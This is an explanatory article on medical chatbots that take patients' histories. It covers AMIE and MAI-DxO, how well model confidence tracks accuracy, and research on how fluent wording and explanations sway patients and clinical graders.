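Doctors use stock hedges too, but they can also hesitate without meaning to, so their speech contains some information they didn't choose to give. Everything a patient sees in a chatbot's reply comes from the same process that produces polished medical prose. Researchers could test whether that prose becomes less smooth when the model is likely to be wrong by having people rate the fluency of replies to cases with known diagnoses. The calibration studies instead examine confidence figures obtained by asking the model for them or by analyzing its internal workings.

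### AMIE's confidence from turn to turn

AMIE keeps a working list of possible diagnoses during the conversation and gives each a probability. Patients don't see the probabilities, but *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) logged them. The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the list at each turn and check it against the final diagnosis, which doctors had established from the patient's records eight weeks after the visit. AMIE itself ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for about the first half of the trial.

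AMIE's leading diagnosis proved correct in 55 of 98 conversations and incorrect in the other 43. In both groups, the probability AMIE assigned to its leading diagnosis tended to rise as the conversation went on, and the entropy of its whole list of diagnoses tended to fall. The two groups did not differ significantly in uncertainty, but the successful conversations had more accurate lists from the first turn, and those lists improved with further questions. In the other 43, the lists were about as accurate at the end as at the start, even though AMIE had become more confident.

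*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an experiment by Oskamp in which clinicians assessed one patient in stages, receiving more information at each stage. Their confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy rose only modestly. Each new fact can make a patient's story feel more complete, even if it doesn't help distinguish one diagnosis from another.

In Friedman's study, confident internists were right about 68% of the time and doubtful ones about 38%. Brodeur and colleagues cite this study and one other when they compare their result with research on doctors, but their description of physicians' confidence as unrelated to accuracy is too strong.

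In 33 of AMIE's 43 "unsuccessful" conversations, the correct diagnosis, or something very close to it, was lower on its list, which makes the result less damning. Some uncertainty about the leading diagnosis was appropriate in those cases, but the list as a whole was not wrong. In many cases, the final diagnosis was only a doctor's best judgment and had not been confirmed by a test.

The sample of 98 conversations was also small. Lakhlifi and colleagues found their four-point difference in confidence using 3,120 decisions, and a sample of 98 could easily miss a difference that small. The two studies therefore don't show that doctors have insight into their errors and AMIE has none. AMIE's rising confidence was still a poor reason to believe its leading diagnosis.

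### Internal and stated probabilities

Developers can get a model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to words, asking it for a percentage, or asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) used the first two methods with descriptions of mouth lesions. For the first, the researchers told the model to answer with only the number of one option, then recorded the probability it gave that number. For the second, they asked the model for its best guesses and a percentage for each.

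A model's internal probabilities can indicate how likely its answers are to be correct. *Just how sure are you* (2026), a paper on questions about medical images, summarizes earlier research in which these probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining but became less reliable after preference tuning. Shaikh and colleagues found that preference tuning also worsened the timing of a small model's questions. If both effects occur in current chatbots, the training that makes them pleasant to talk to also makes their probabilities a less reliable measure of doubt.

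A model's internal probabilities are harder to interpret when it answers in free text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. The model produced the term in five pieces, starting with "Ant". Its confidence in that first piece was very low, but once it had written "Ant", the remaining pieces were highly predictable. Averaging over the pieces therefore gave the wrong diagnosis a confidence of 0.754.

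In a hypothetical example, a model writes a diagnostic term in five pieces. The first has a probability of 17% and the other four have 90% each. The average is about 75%, but the probability of the whole term is all five multiplied together, or about 11%. The average mostly measures how predictable the rest of the spelling is after the first piece. Averaging therefore counts something close to fluency as confidence in the diagnosis.

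Asking a model the same question repeatedly has a different weakness. If a patient reports only a fever, the cause could be flu, a cold or pneumonia, so the model's answers should vary. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* points out that common diseases dominate the data models learn from, which can distort how often they give each answer. A model that answers "flu" every time may therefore look certain even when the patient has told it almost nothing.

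A percentage that the model states itself is the easiest measure of confidence to use, because anyone can read it without access to the model's internals. But according to *Just how sure are you*, stated confidence is poorly calibrated unless developers train for it. The chatbots in the earlier study of psychiatric emergencies, for example, were highly confident even when they underrated an emergency. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), models also chose from a fixed set of verbal terms, which the researchers converted to probabilities, but a patient who reads "likely" doesn't have that conversion.

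Software need not be poorly calibrated. *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* compared physicians with Ada, a symptom checker, on patients who might have had rheumatic disease. Both mostly gave meaningfully higher probabilities to correct leading diagnoses than to incorrect ones. But in the difficult cases, Ada gave higher probabilities to its wrong diagnoses. Its confidence was therefore least useful in the cases where a patient would need it most, and roughly the same was true of the 118 internists.

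Developers can also train a language model to state its confidence more accurately. *ConfTuner* (2025) starts from the observation that ordinary training never explicitly teaches this. It uses a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true one. A well-known example is the Brier score:

Penalty = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model is right two thirds of the time on a certain kind of case. If it always says 90%, its average penalty is about 0.28. If it always says 67%, the penalty falls to about 0.22, and no other figure does better. After enough training of this kind, a stated percentage, and potentially a hedge, could be informative.

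### How far the contrast holds

The contrast between doctors and chatbots holds best for manner of speaking. A doctor's manner reveals a little about the doctor's confidence, but there is no comparable reason to expect a chatbot's polish to vary with its confidence in an answer. Still, a doctor's manner is only a weak clue to whether the diagnosis is right, so patients lose little information when they switch to a chatbot. The larger risk is that they were already giving this clue too much weight.

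The contrast between doctors and models is much weaker for confidence itself. Both can be confidently wrong, and both can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In most studies that measured it, doctors were somewhat more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Models' internal probabilities can also be higher for correct answers, depending on the model, its training and how the probabilities are extracted. Few studies have given doctors and current language models the same cases and compared their confidence on the same scale, so it would be premature to claim that either is better at judging its own accuracy.

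A chatbot can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to ask an important question. In the earlier headache calculation, 20 of 1,000 people had a bleed. A chatbot that didn't ask how quickly the pain came on could say it was 98% sure there was no bleed, and it would be exactly right on average. But it would give the same 98% to the 116 people who would have reported a sudden onset, 18 of whom had a bleed. Calibration describes how well confidence fits the facts a doctor or model already has, but a patient also needs to know whether one more question could change the advice.

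## How polished talk affects patients and professional graders

The woman with the headache couldn't have noticed the missing question about how quickly her pain came on unless she already knew it mattered. Professionals know more, but they can miss gaps like this too.

### Noticing what is missing

People with half the facts don't seem to feel less informed. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 US adults read about a school whose water supply was drying up and decide whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and a neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and only one side's arguments. They rated the adequacy of their information, and their ability to decide, as highly as the first group did.

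Their decisions differed greatly, though. About 55% of the fully informed group recommended merging, compared with roughly 88% of people who had read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. People who had read only one side were also more confident, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 65 for the fully informed group. After some of them read the other side's arguments, their confidence fell to 67 and their decisions resembled those of the fully informed group.

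The experiment wasn't about health, and a frightened patient may be more suspicious of a quick answer. But the woman with the headache is in a similar position, because every fact the chatbot collected fits a migraine. A cue about what is missing can help people correct this kind of error, according to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, but someone has to provide it.

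*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that omissions can be especially hard for clinicians to find too, because they have to recognize what is absent. Still, in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on AI summaries of patients' records reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. Those physicians could compare the summary with the record, but that comparison wouldn't reveal a fact that nobody had asked the patient for, because the record wouldn't contain it.

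### Telling accurate advice from inaccurate

People don't reliably catch a medical chatbot's mistakes, even when the mistakes are visible in its reply. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. The share of participants who agreed that a reply was accurate ranged from 62% to 87% for accurate replies and from 11% to 36% for inaccurate ones. Trust was about two points lower for the inaccurate replies on a seven-point scale.

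Some of the inaccurate replies were easy to doubt. Only 11% of people accepted one that told a person with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous. The reply that misled the most people attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration, and 36% judged it accurate while another 23% were neutral. The researchers labeled the replies themselves, without a clinician's check, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how well people spot medical errors.

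Some participants also commented that the chatbot should have asked follow-up questions, according to summaries of the comments by two language models. So people can sometimes notice that a chatbot has asked too few questions, although knowing which question it should have asked is harder.

In an earlier experiment, people were much worse at telling good answers from bad. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 96 people read medical questions with answers from either GPT-3 or doctors on a health website, without knowing which. They judged 95% of the AI's high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of its low-accuracy answers, and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice.

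"Low accuracy" here meant that most of the four physicians who checked an answer had doubts about it, so not all of these answers were plainly false. The AI's answers weren't longer than the doctors', but participants found them easier to understand. This clarity may explain some of their appeal, although the experiment didn't test it separately.

People also judge advice by whether it matches what they expect. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 US adults accurate advice that was either intuitive or counterintuitive. Participants found the intuitive advice more credible, especially when the patient had chest pain. The difference was at least comparable to the effect of attributing the advice to a human nurse instead of an AI. This suggests that errors are hardest to catch when they sound like common sense. For example, a woman who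 has slept badly during a stressful week may accept a wrong diagnosis of migraine because she already half expects it.

Some training seems to help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers in India on fairly clear-cut scenarios, and their odds of trusting correct advice were nearly four times their odds of trusting incorrect advice. When the chatbot presented itself as the health department's, they followed only 9.1% of its incorrect answers, apparently because the interface slowed them down.

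### What a written explanation adds

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations change the way people use an AI's diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Its two main experiments involved nearly 800 people, including 623 members of the public with no medical background.

Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI misdiagnosed two of the 12. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

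| What people saw with the diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Overall, they raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis alone, but this advantage wasn't statistically significant, and it depended on the AI being right ten times out of 12.

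If the figures in the table held for a less accurate AI, a written explanation would do better than a bare diagnosis only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. No model reached that level when it had to interview simulated patients about cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Those cases were much harder than telling two kinds of mole apart, so the comparison is only a warning that explaining a diagnosis well can make things worse if the diagnosis rests on a poor history.

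The explanations rarely mentioned signs that weren't in the photograph, but they were misleading because they treated ambiguous features as clear evidence. For one harmless mole, the explanation of the AI's wrong diagnosis included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson can see that this is true but doesn't know how much asymmetry is normal. Zewe also reports, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

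Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Wrong suggestions from the AI barely changed their accuracy. But without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Lay people started at almost 70% on an easier task, so comparing the two groups gives weaker evidence that expertise protects against wrong suggestions than it seems to.

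A fairer comparison is between the physicians and 320 medical students who did the same task. The students were more likely to be "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu attributes this to experts checking an explanation against what they already know. For people with less experience, he says, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

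The physicians were also affected. When they saw the AI's diagnosis and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first. Maximin Lange, who studies medical AI, says in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that disagreeing with a fluent system on a busy shift takes considerable mental effort.

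The study doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because the written explanations also contained extra information and the prompt may have given them a confident tone. Participants had only a photograph and could not question a patient. The results show that a good explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong diagnosis, but not how often people overlook an incomplete history.

### Length, tone and warnings

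*Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on managing diabetes, uses the term "fluency illusion" for misplaced confidence in well-written advice. The best evidence that wording alone can raise confidence comes from outside medicine. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people how likely it was that a model's answers to trivia and exam questions were right.

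People's confidence would be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, so they contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

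Open admissions of doubt lowered people's confidence. When the researchers simulated a model that said "I am not sure" only when its internal probability was low, people's confidence matched its accuracy better. Denecke and Gabarron, by contrast, found that people thought the chatbot sounded confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. One of the tentative replies said the headache was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", which many people would hear as reassurance.

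In that study, people's opinion of the advice also seems to have influenced how they judged its tone. Every accurate reply was rated as sounding more confident than every inaccurate one, whatever its wording.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) found that a more human voice didn't make an AI more persuasive. In the study, 81 people read short cases, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and then heard the AI's recommendation in either an expressive voice, with audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um", or a flat, synthetic one. When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time, and the voice made no significant difference.

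The researchers had written two or three sentences of reasons for every possible diagnosis, so the AI sounded plausible whichever one it recommended. The study had no version without reasons, so it isn't clear how much the reasons contributed. Participants who changed their minds weren't necessarily making a mistake, because the cases had no official right answer.

Elaborate language doesn't always distort people's judgment. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used tasks unrelated to medicine and found no evidence that an explanation's style substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

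Warnings can reduce trust without improving judgment. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 people saw either a standard disclaimer or a fuller account of the risks of language models. The fuller account lowered trust, especially when it concerned health, but it didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. A general warning applies equally to good and bad replies, so it doesn't help the woman with the headache notice that the reply she received didn't ask about onset.

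### The Dr Fox lecture

Professionals gave favorable ratings to polished nonsense long before chatbots existed. In an experiment published in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor and introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behavior. They coached him to give a warm, funny lecture on game theory in physician education while contradicting himself, making up words and drawing conclusions that didn't follow. The three audiences, two of which watched a recording, totaled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. Their feedback was mostly favorable, and nobody detected the hoax.

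The experiment had no comparison lecture with real content and didn't test what the audience had learned. The listeners weren't experts in game theory, and the feedback form asked largely about presentation, such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject and put his material across in an interesting way. He did both, so many of the favorable answers were fair.

Later researchers varied the liveliness and the content of lectures separately. In a 1982 review of those experiments, Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry concluded that a lively manner affected ratings much more than learning, while content affected learning more than ratings. In a 2014 study, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new groups of students. They also enjoyed the lecture, but when asked directly, they didn't claim to have learned much.

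The Dr Fox lecture is therefore better evidence that feedback forms are flawed than that experts are gullible. If a form's questions are about manner, a speaker with a good manner will score well. The "questioning skill" score in *AIPatient Arena* had a similar flaw, since it deducted nothing for questions the model never asked.

### The halo effect in clinical ratings

The halo effect is a rating error in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men for intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too closely related to be independent judgments.

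In an OSCE, an examiner has a few minutes to watch a candidate, complete a checklist and often give an overall rating. A candidate who speaks smoothly might get credit for a question they only half asked, or a high overall rating despite several gaps. But a strong correlation between marks for manner and marks for history-taking doesn't prove this happened, because some candidates are good at both.

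The overall rating may be more vulnerable to polished talk than the individual marks are. In the Japanese OSCE described earlier, it tracked language far more closely than history-taking.

Health professionals often prefer a chatbot's writing to a doctor's. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study in which professionals compared chatbot and physician replies to 195 questions from a public forum. They preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated its replies good or very good 3.6 times as often as the physicians', and empathetic or very empathetic 9.8 times as often. The chatbot's replies were also much longer. Its replies may have been better, so the study doesn't establish that the professionals overrated them.

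A smaller study provides some evidence against a strong halo effect. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Kaur and colleagues had 49 health professionals evaluate 20 replies to patients, half by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. GPT-3.5 scored higher for empathy and readability, but not significantly higher for accuracy or relevance. A strong halo effect should have raised the accuracy and relevance scores too, although 20 replies are too few to rule out a modest effect.

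Graders can also notice poor questioning when the grading form covers it. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, reviewers assessed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages under separate headings. For 139 general messages, they listed rapport as a strength in 51% of drafts and a limitation in 19%, but information gathering as a strength in 30% and a limitation in 37%. One overall mark for communication could have hidden that difference.

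Ratings of completeness are less helpful than they sound. Evaluators often judge AI answers more complete than doctors' answers, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, and the AI answers tend to be longer. But a reply can cover everything a patient might want to know about migraine and still lack the fact that would show whether she has it.

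Knowing whether an AI or a doctor wrote an answer can also influence graders. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who didn't know the source gave the AI's and the doctors' answers similar marks for accuracy and completeness, while those who knew gave the AI's answers lower marks. The two groups were small and had different members, but the result suggests that prejudice against AI can offset any advantage its answers get from polish.

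Language models used as judges may have particular difficulty detecting omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text removed from a document. They did poorly even though they were given the original, and fewer omissions made the task harder. They did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. Newer models may have improved, but judging a consultation is harder because there is no original that includes the missing question.

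A marking scheme with a line for each necessary question works much like those placeholders. The automated judge in *AIPatient Arena* reported missing past medical histories because its coverage score required it to check for them.

None of these studies gave graders the same incomplete consultation in both a polished and a clumsy version, so they can't show how much polish adds to a score or whether it sways physicians more than automated judges.

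### The clinical value of a good manner

A doctor's manner can also affect the history, because patients decide what to reveal. In two US surveys that Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues published in 2018, about 60 to 80% of respondents had withheld medically relevant information from a clinician. Their most common reason was that they didn't want the clinician to judge or lecture them. A doctor who seems unlikely to do either may hear more about drinking or missed medicines. However, respondents were reporting their own motives, and the surveys didn't test whether a kinder doctor would have learned more.

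Some people may find it easier to confide in a machine. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, participants who believed their virtual interviewer was automated reported less fear of disclosing personal information than those who believed a person was controlling it.

Trust also matters after history-taking. Landrum and colleagues cite research in which trust in medical professionals predicts whether people follow treatment recommendations, take preventive measures and seek care. These correlations could partly arise because patients trust their doctors more when treatment goes well. Randomized trials avoid that problem, and in 2014 John Kelley and colleagues combined 13 that tested efforts to improve the relationship between clinicians and patients. They found a small but statistically significant benefit to health.

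This evidence is mostly about empathy and trust, and a doctor can have both without speaking fluently. It is a good reason to want a chatbot that patients feel comfortable with, but the chatbot still has to ask about their symptoms. The woman with the headache had no reason to hide how her pain began and would probably have told anyone who asked. The chatbot's kindness may also make her more likely to follow its advice to stay at home.

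## What systems built to take histories achieve

Developers can build a system that is pleasant to talk to and also asks for the information it needs. The best-documented example is AMIE, Google's research system. Doctors who read its interviews found few gaps in the histories it took.

### How AMIE runs an interview

The version of AMIE that Brodeur and colleagues tested in a Boston clinic was Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, with detailed instructions and no additional medical training. Its developers refined those instructions using clinicians' comments and practice conversations with AI-simulated patients.

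During a conversation, AMIE keeps notes that the patient doesn't see. They contain an up-to-date summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis, a list of information gaps and a draft plan for tests and treatment. The conversation goes through five phases, each with its own instructions:

1. **Intake.** AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. **History-taking.** It chooses questions according to its current differential and the gaps on its list.
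3. **Diagnostic validation.** It asks questions that could separate the remaining diagnoses or change its mind, then summarizes what it has understood and invites corrections.
4. **Assessment.** Only now does it present possible diagnoses.
5. **Wrap-up.** It answers the patient's questions and can still revise its assessment.

The chatbot in the headache case went almost directly from the first phase to the fourth. In AMIE's design, the validation phase between the first guess and the advice prompts the model to look for facts that don't fit a migraine. But AMIE generates its list of gaps from its own differential, so it may not list the speed of onset as a gap if the differential doesn't include a bleed.

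### AMIE and doctors with the same actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* in 2025, compared an earlier version of AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in a remote OSCE. Patient-actors played 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India, typing to either AMIE or a doctor without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

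The researchers also had AMIE diagnose the cases from the doctors' transcripts. It did about as well as it had with its own transcripts, and better than the doctors. This suggests that AMIE and the doctors had collected about equally useful information, and that AMIE's advantage came mostly from interpreting it. Ravenda and colleagues later used the same kind of swap to show how much the interviewer matters.

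Matching doctors at gathering information is a good result for a machine, but these doctors were working by text chat, which few of them use to see patients, and they might have learned more by talking. Google has since shown AMIE holding live video consultations, though again only in simulated settings (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*).

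### Real patients in Boston

The clinic study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and their clinician then received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the chat caused serious distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

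Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 went on to their appointment. No physician stopped a conversation for safety reasons, which is reassuring, but a system that needed stopping in 3% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 conversations without a stop.

AMIE's first-choice diagnosis matched the final one in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). The final diagnosis was among its top three in 73 cases (75%) and somewhere in its list of up to seven in 88 (90%). Accuracy tended to be lower in the 46 cases where a test had confirmed the final diagnosis than in the other 52.

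The 56% is at the bottom of the 56% to 88% range that Zander collected for doctors diagnosing from the history. But AMIE had a harder task than some of those doctors. It had no referral letter or access to the clinic's records, and it did not make the final diagnosis that the researchers judged it against.

Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

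The clinicians compared with AMIE could examine the patient, which AMIE couldn't, but many of them had also read AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses. In 57% of the 44 cases where clinicians said they had reviewed this material, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. A similar rating could therefore partly reflect AMIE's influence on the clinicians.

### How complete the histories were

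Eight internists graded the conversations, with three grading each one. They judged the past medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. In 43 cases they accepted the omission of the family history, which may not be needed for a complaint such as a sore throat. These decisions suggest that they looked for omissions and considered whether each one mattered.

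In *AIPatient Arena*, models omitted past medical history in 62% to 95% of cases, while AMIE's coverage of it was inadequate in 2%. AMIE's design probably explains some of this difference, but AMIE also didn't have *AIPatient Arena*'s limit of 15 questions, and its patients had a single, mostly milder complaint, whereas those in *AIPatient Arena* had been in intensive care.

The grading in Boston was also more forgiving. The researchers took the median of the three grades, so if one grader noticed a serious gap and the other two didn't, the case still passed. The grading forms had separate lines for different parts of the history, which helps graders notice omissions. But a line such as "past medical history" is much less specific than a list of the questions a particular case requires.

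The study also had no comparison group of patients who talked to Gemini without the phases and notes, or to a nurse. It therefore can't show how much the design contributed, or whether a person would have taken a better history in the same time.

The clinicians who used AMIE's results judged it less favorably than its ratings would suggest. Those interviewed compared its transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, though they often found them more detailed than standard intake notes. The supervising physicians placed AMIE at the level of a resident, a qualified doctor in specialist training.

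### Few emergencies to miss

Patients were invited to chat with AMIE only after the clinic's triage staff had decided they didn't need emergency care. The study also excluded people who were known to be pregnant, had mental health complaints or couldn't use a laptop or desktop computer. Participants were younger than the clinic's urgent patients as a whole, and the supervisors noticed that older patients, with their long lists of medicines and illnesses, took longer to interview.

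These were reasonable precautions for a first study, but they removed most of the cases in which a missed red flag would matter. If 2% of the remaining patients had a dangerous condition, the study would have included about two of them, and a system that missed half of such conditions would have had a one in four chance of catching both. The woman with the headache hadn't spoken to any triage staff, so she is outside the group that AMIE has been shown to serve well.

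The triage did not catch that two people wanted help with something other than the complaint in their record, one involving pregnancy and the other mental health. This came out during the chat, and the researchers withdrew them from the study.

In another chat, the supervisor asked the patient about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency. The patient didn't have the condition, so the conversation counts as safe, but the supervisor evidently wanted to know more than AMIE had established. This is the study's closest parallel to the omission in the headache case, and a doctor was present who could correct it.

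### Three interventions or six

The March 2026 preprint reports that supervisors spoke up in three cases. One asked about a possible emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, by Google's Schaekermann (2026). Reports of the *Lancet* version give higher numbers. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one hallucination (a statement the model made up) and five conversations in which supervisors added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six", which matches those figures if the hallucination occurred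 in a separate conversation from the other five.

The wrong date for the operation is probably the hallucination. The other two remarks in the preprint would then be among the five additions, leaving three that the preprint didn't count. A likely source of those three is the debriefing immediately after each chat, when supervisors talked to the patient and had instructions to clarify information and correct errors. A broader definition could have included more of what they said there. This is an inference from the two sets of numbers, and the larger figure is safer to use.

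A doctor corrected or added something in up to about 6% of the conversations, though none met the criteria for stopping. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe the approach would be without that supervision. The researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

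One clinician rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious. A thorough differential should include dangerous conditions even when they are unlikely, but showing it to patients days before their appointment can worry them.

### MAI-DxO and the gatekeeper

Microsoft has tested a different design on much harder cases. Its program, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents as if they were a panel of doctors. They propose diagnoses, debate them and agree on the next question or test. In the version Microsoft first described in 2025, one agent's job was to look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a direct countermeasure to premature closure.

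The test, called SDBench, starts with a short summary of a patient. A separate model, the gatekeeper, holds the rest of the case and reveals a detail, such as travel abroad, only when the panel or a doctor specifically asks for it. Each visit and test adds to an estimated bill, so requesting everything is expensive.

*Science* published the MAI-DxO results on October 22, 2026. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could look things up, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, it was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Physicians without reference materials got 22% of the difficult cases right, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

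These scores are far above the 54% that the best interviewer achieved in *Hx2Dx* on other cases from the same journal. The two tests used different models, cases and marking, so the difference can't be credited to the panel. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the study's own data show much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the panel adding to it. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

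The physicians were also at a disadvantage on the difficult cases because hospitals would normally give these to specialists or a whole team, and no specialists took part. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison for generalists, and the gap there was smaller but still large.

SDBench tests whether a system asks for what it needs, since the system doesn't get facts it doesn't request. But it scores the final diagnosis, which depends on reasoning as well as asking. It also lets systems order tests, so a panel that took a poor history could still reach the right diagnosis by ordering the right scan or biopsy. A chatbot talking to someone at home doesn't have that option.

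The gatekeeper is also easier to question than a patient. It looks up answers in the case file, whereas a patient may not know what "photophobia" means, may forget a medicine or may be too embarrassed to mention drinking. The emergency cases came from hospital records, which contain only what the original staff asked, measured and wrote down. If the staff never recorded how quickly a headache came on, asking about it gives a system no new information.

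EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation "did not establish patient outcomes". Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital behind the AMIE study, on research with real patients in the emergency department and on the wards. That research could show whether the system asks questions as well when people answer them as it did in the simulation.

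### Required red-flag questions

AMIE and MAI-DxO both choose their questions as they go. A simpler remedy is to require certain questions regardless of the model's working diagnosis. This would guard against AMIE's potential blind spot, because a fixed list for headaches would include a question about sudden onset even if a brain bleed was not among the model's candidate diagnoses.

Medical staff tend to record required items in ordinary practice, as the German emergency department's headache notes showed for age and fever. The evidence is weaker for chatbots. When Hua and colleagues told three models to ask about urgency before giving advice, two still didn't ask the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines. A general instruction to check for danger leaves the model to work out what to check. A stricter design would specify each question and use separate software to withhold advice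 until the patient had answered.

Such a list also needs sensible rules for what to do with the answers. Suppose it has seven red flags, and each occurs in 10% of people with a harmless headache, independently of the others. Then about 52% of them have at least one:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

In the earlier calculation, 980 of 1,000 people had no bleed. A checklist that sent anyone with any red flag to hospital would send about 511 of those 980 unnecessarily, compared with 98 when only sudden onset counted. Using the same invented weights, the checklist would cause about 511 units of harm even if it caught every bleed, which is more than the 178 from asking about onset alone but less than the 800 from telling everyone to stay at home.

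Real red flags overlap, and some are much rarer than 10% in harmless headaches, so the true number of false alarms could be lower. But a system that asks every question on a list still has to weigh the answers. An older patient with a mild, familiar headache and a patient whose pain peaked within a minute may each have one red flag but need different advice.

### Taking the history without giving advice

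Another remedy is to stop the interviewing system from giving patients advice. Brodeur and colleagues describe an earlier simulated study in which AMIE ended each conversation once it had a sufficient history and sent its differential diagnosis and plan only to a supervising physician. Under this arrangement, it outperformed nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians at producing histories, diagnoses and plans that the supervisor could use.

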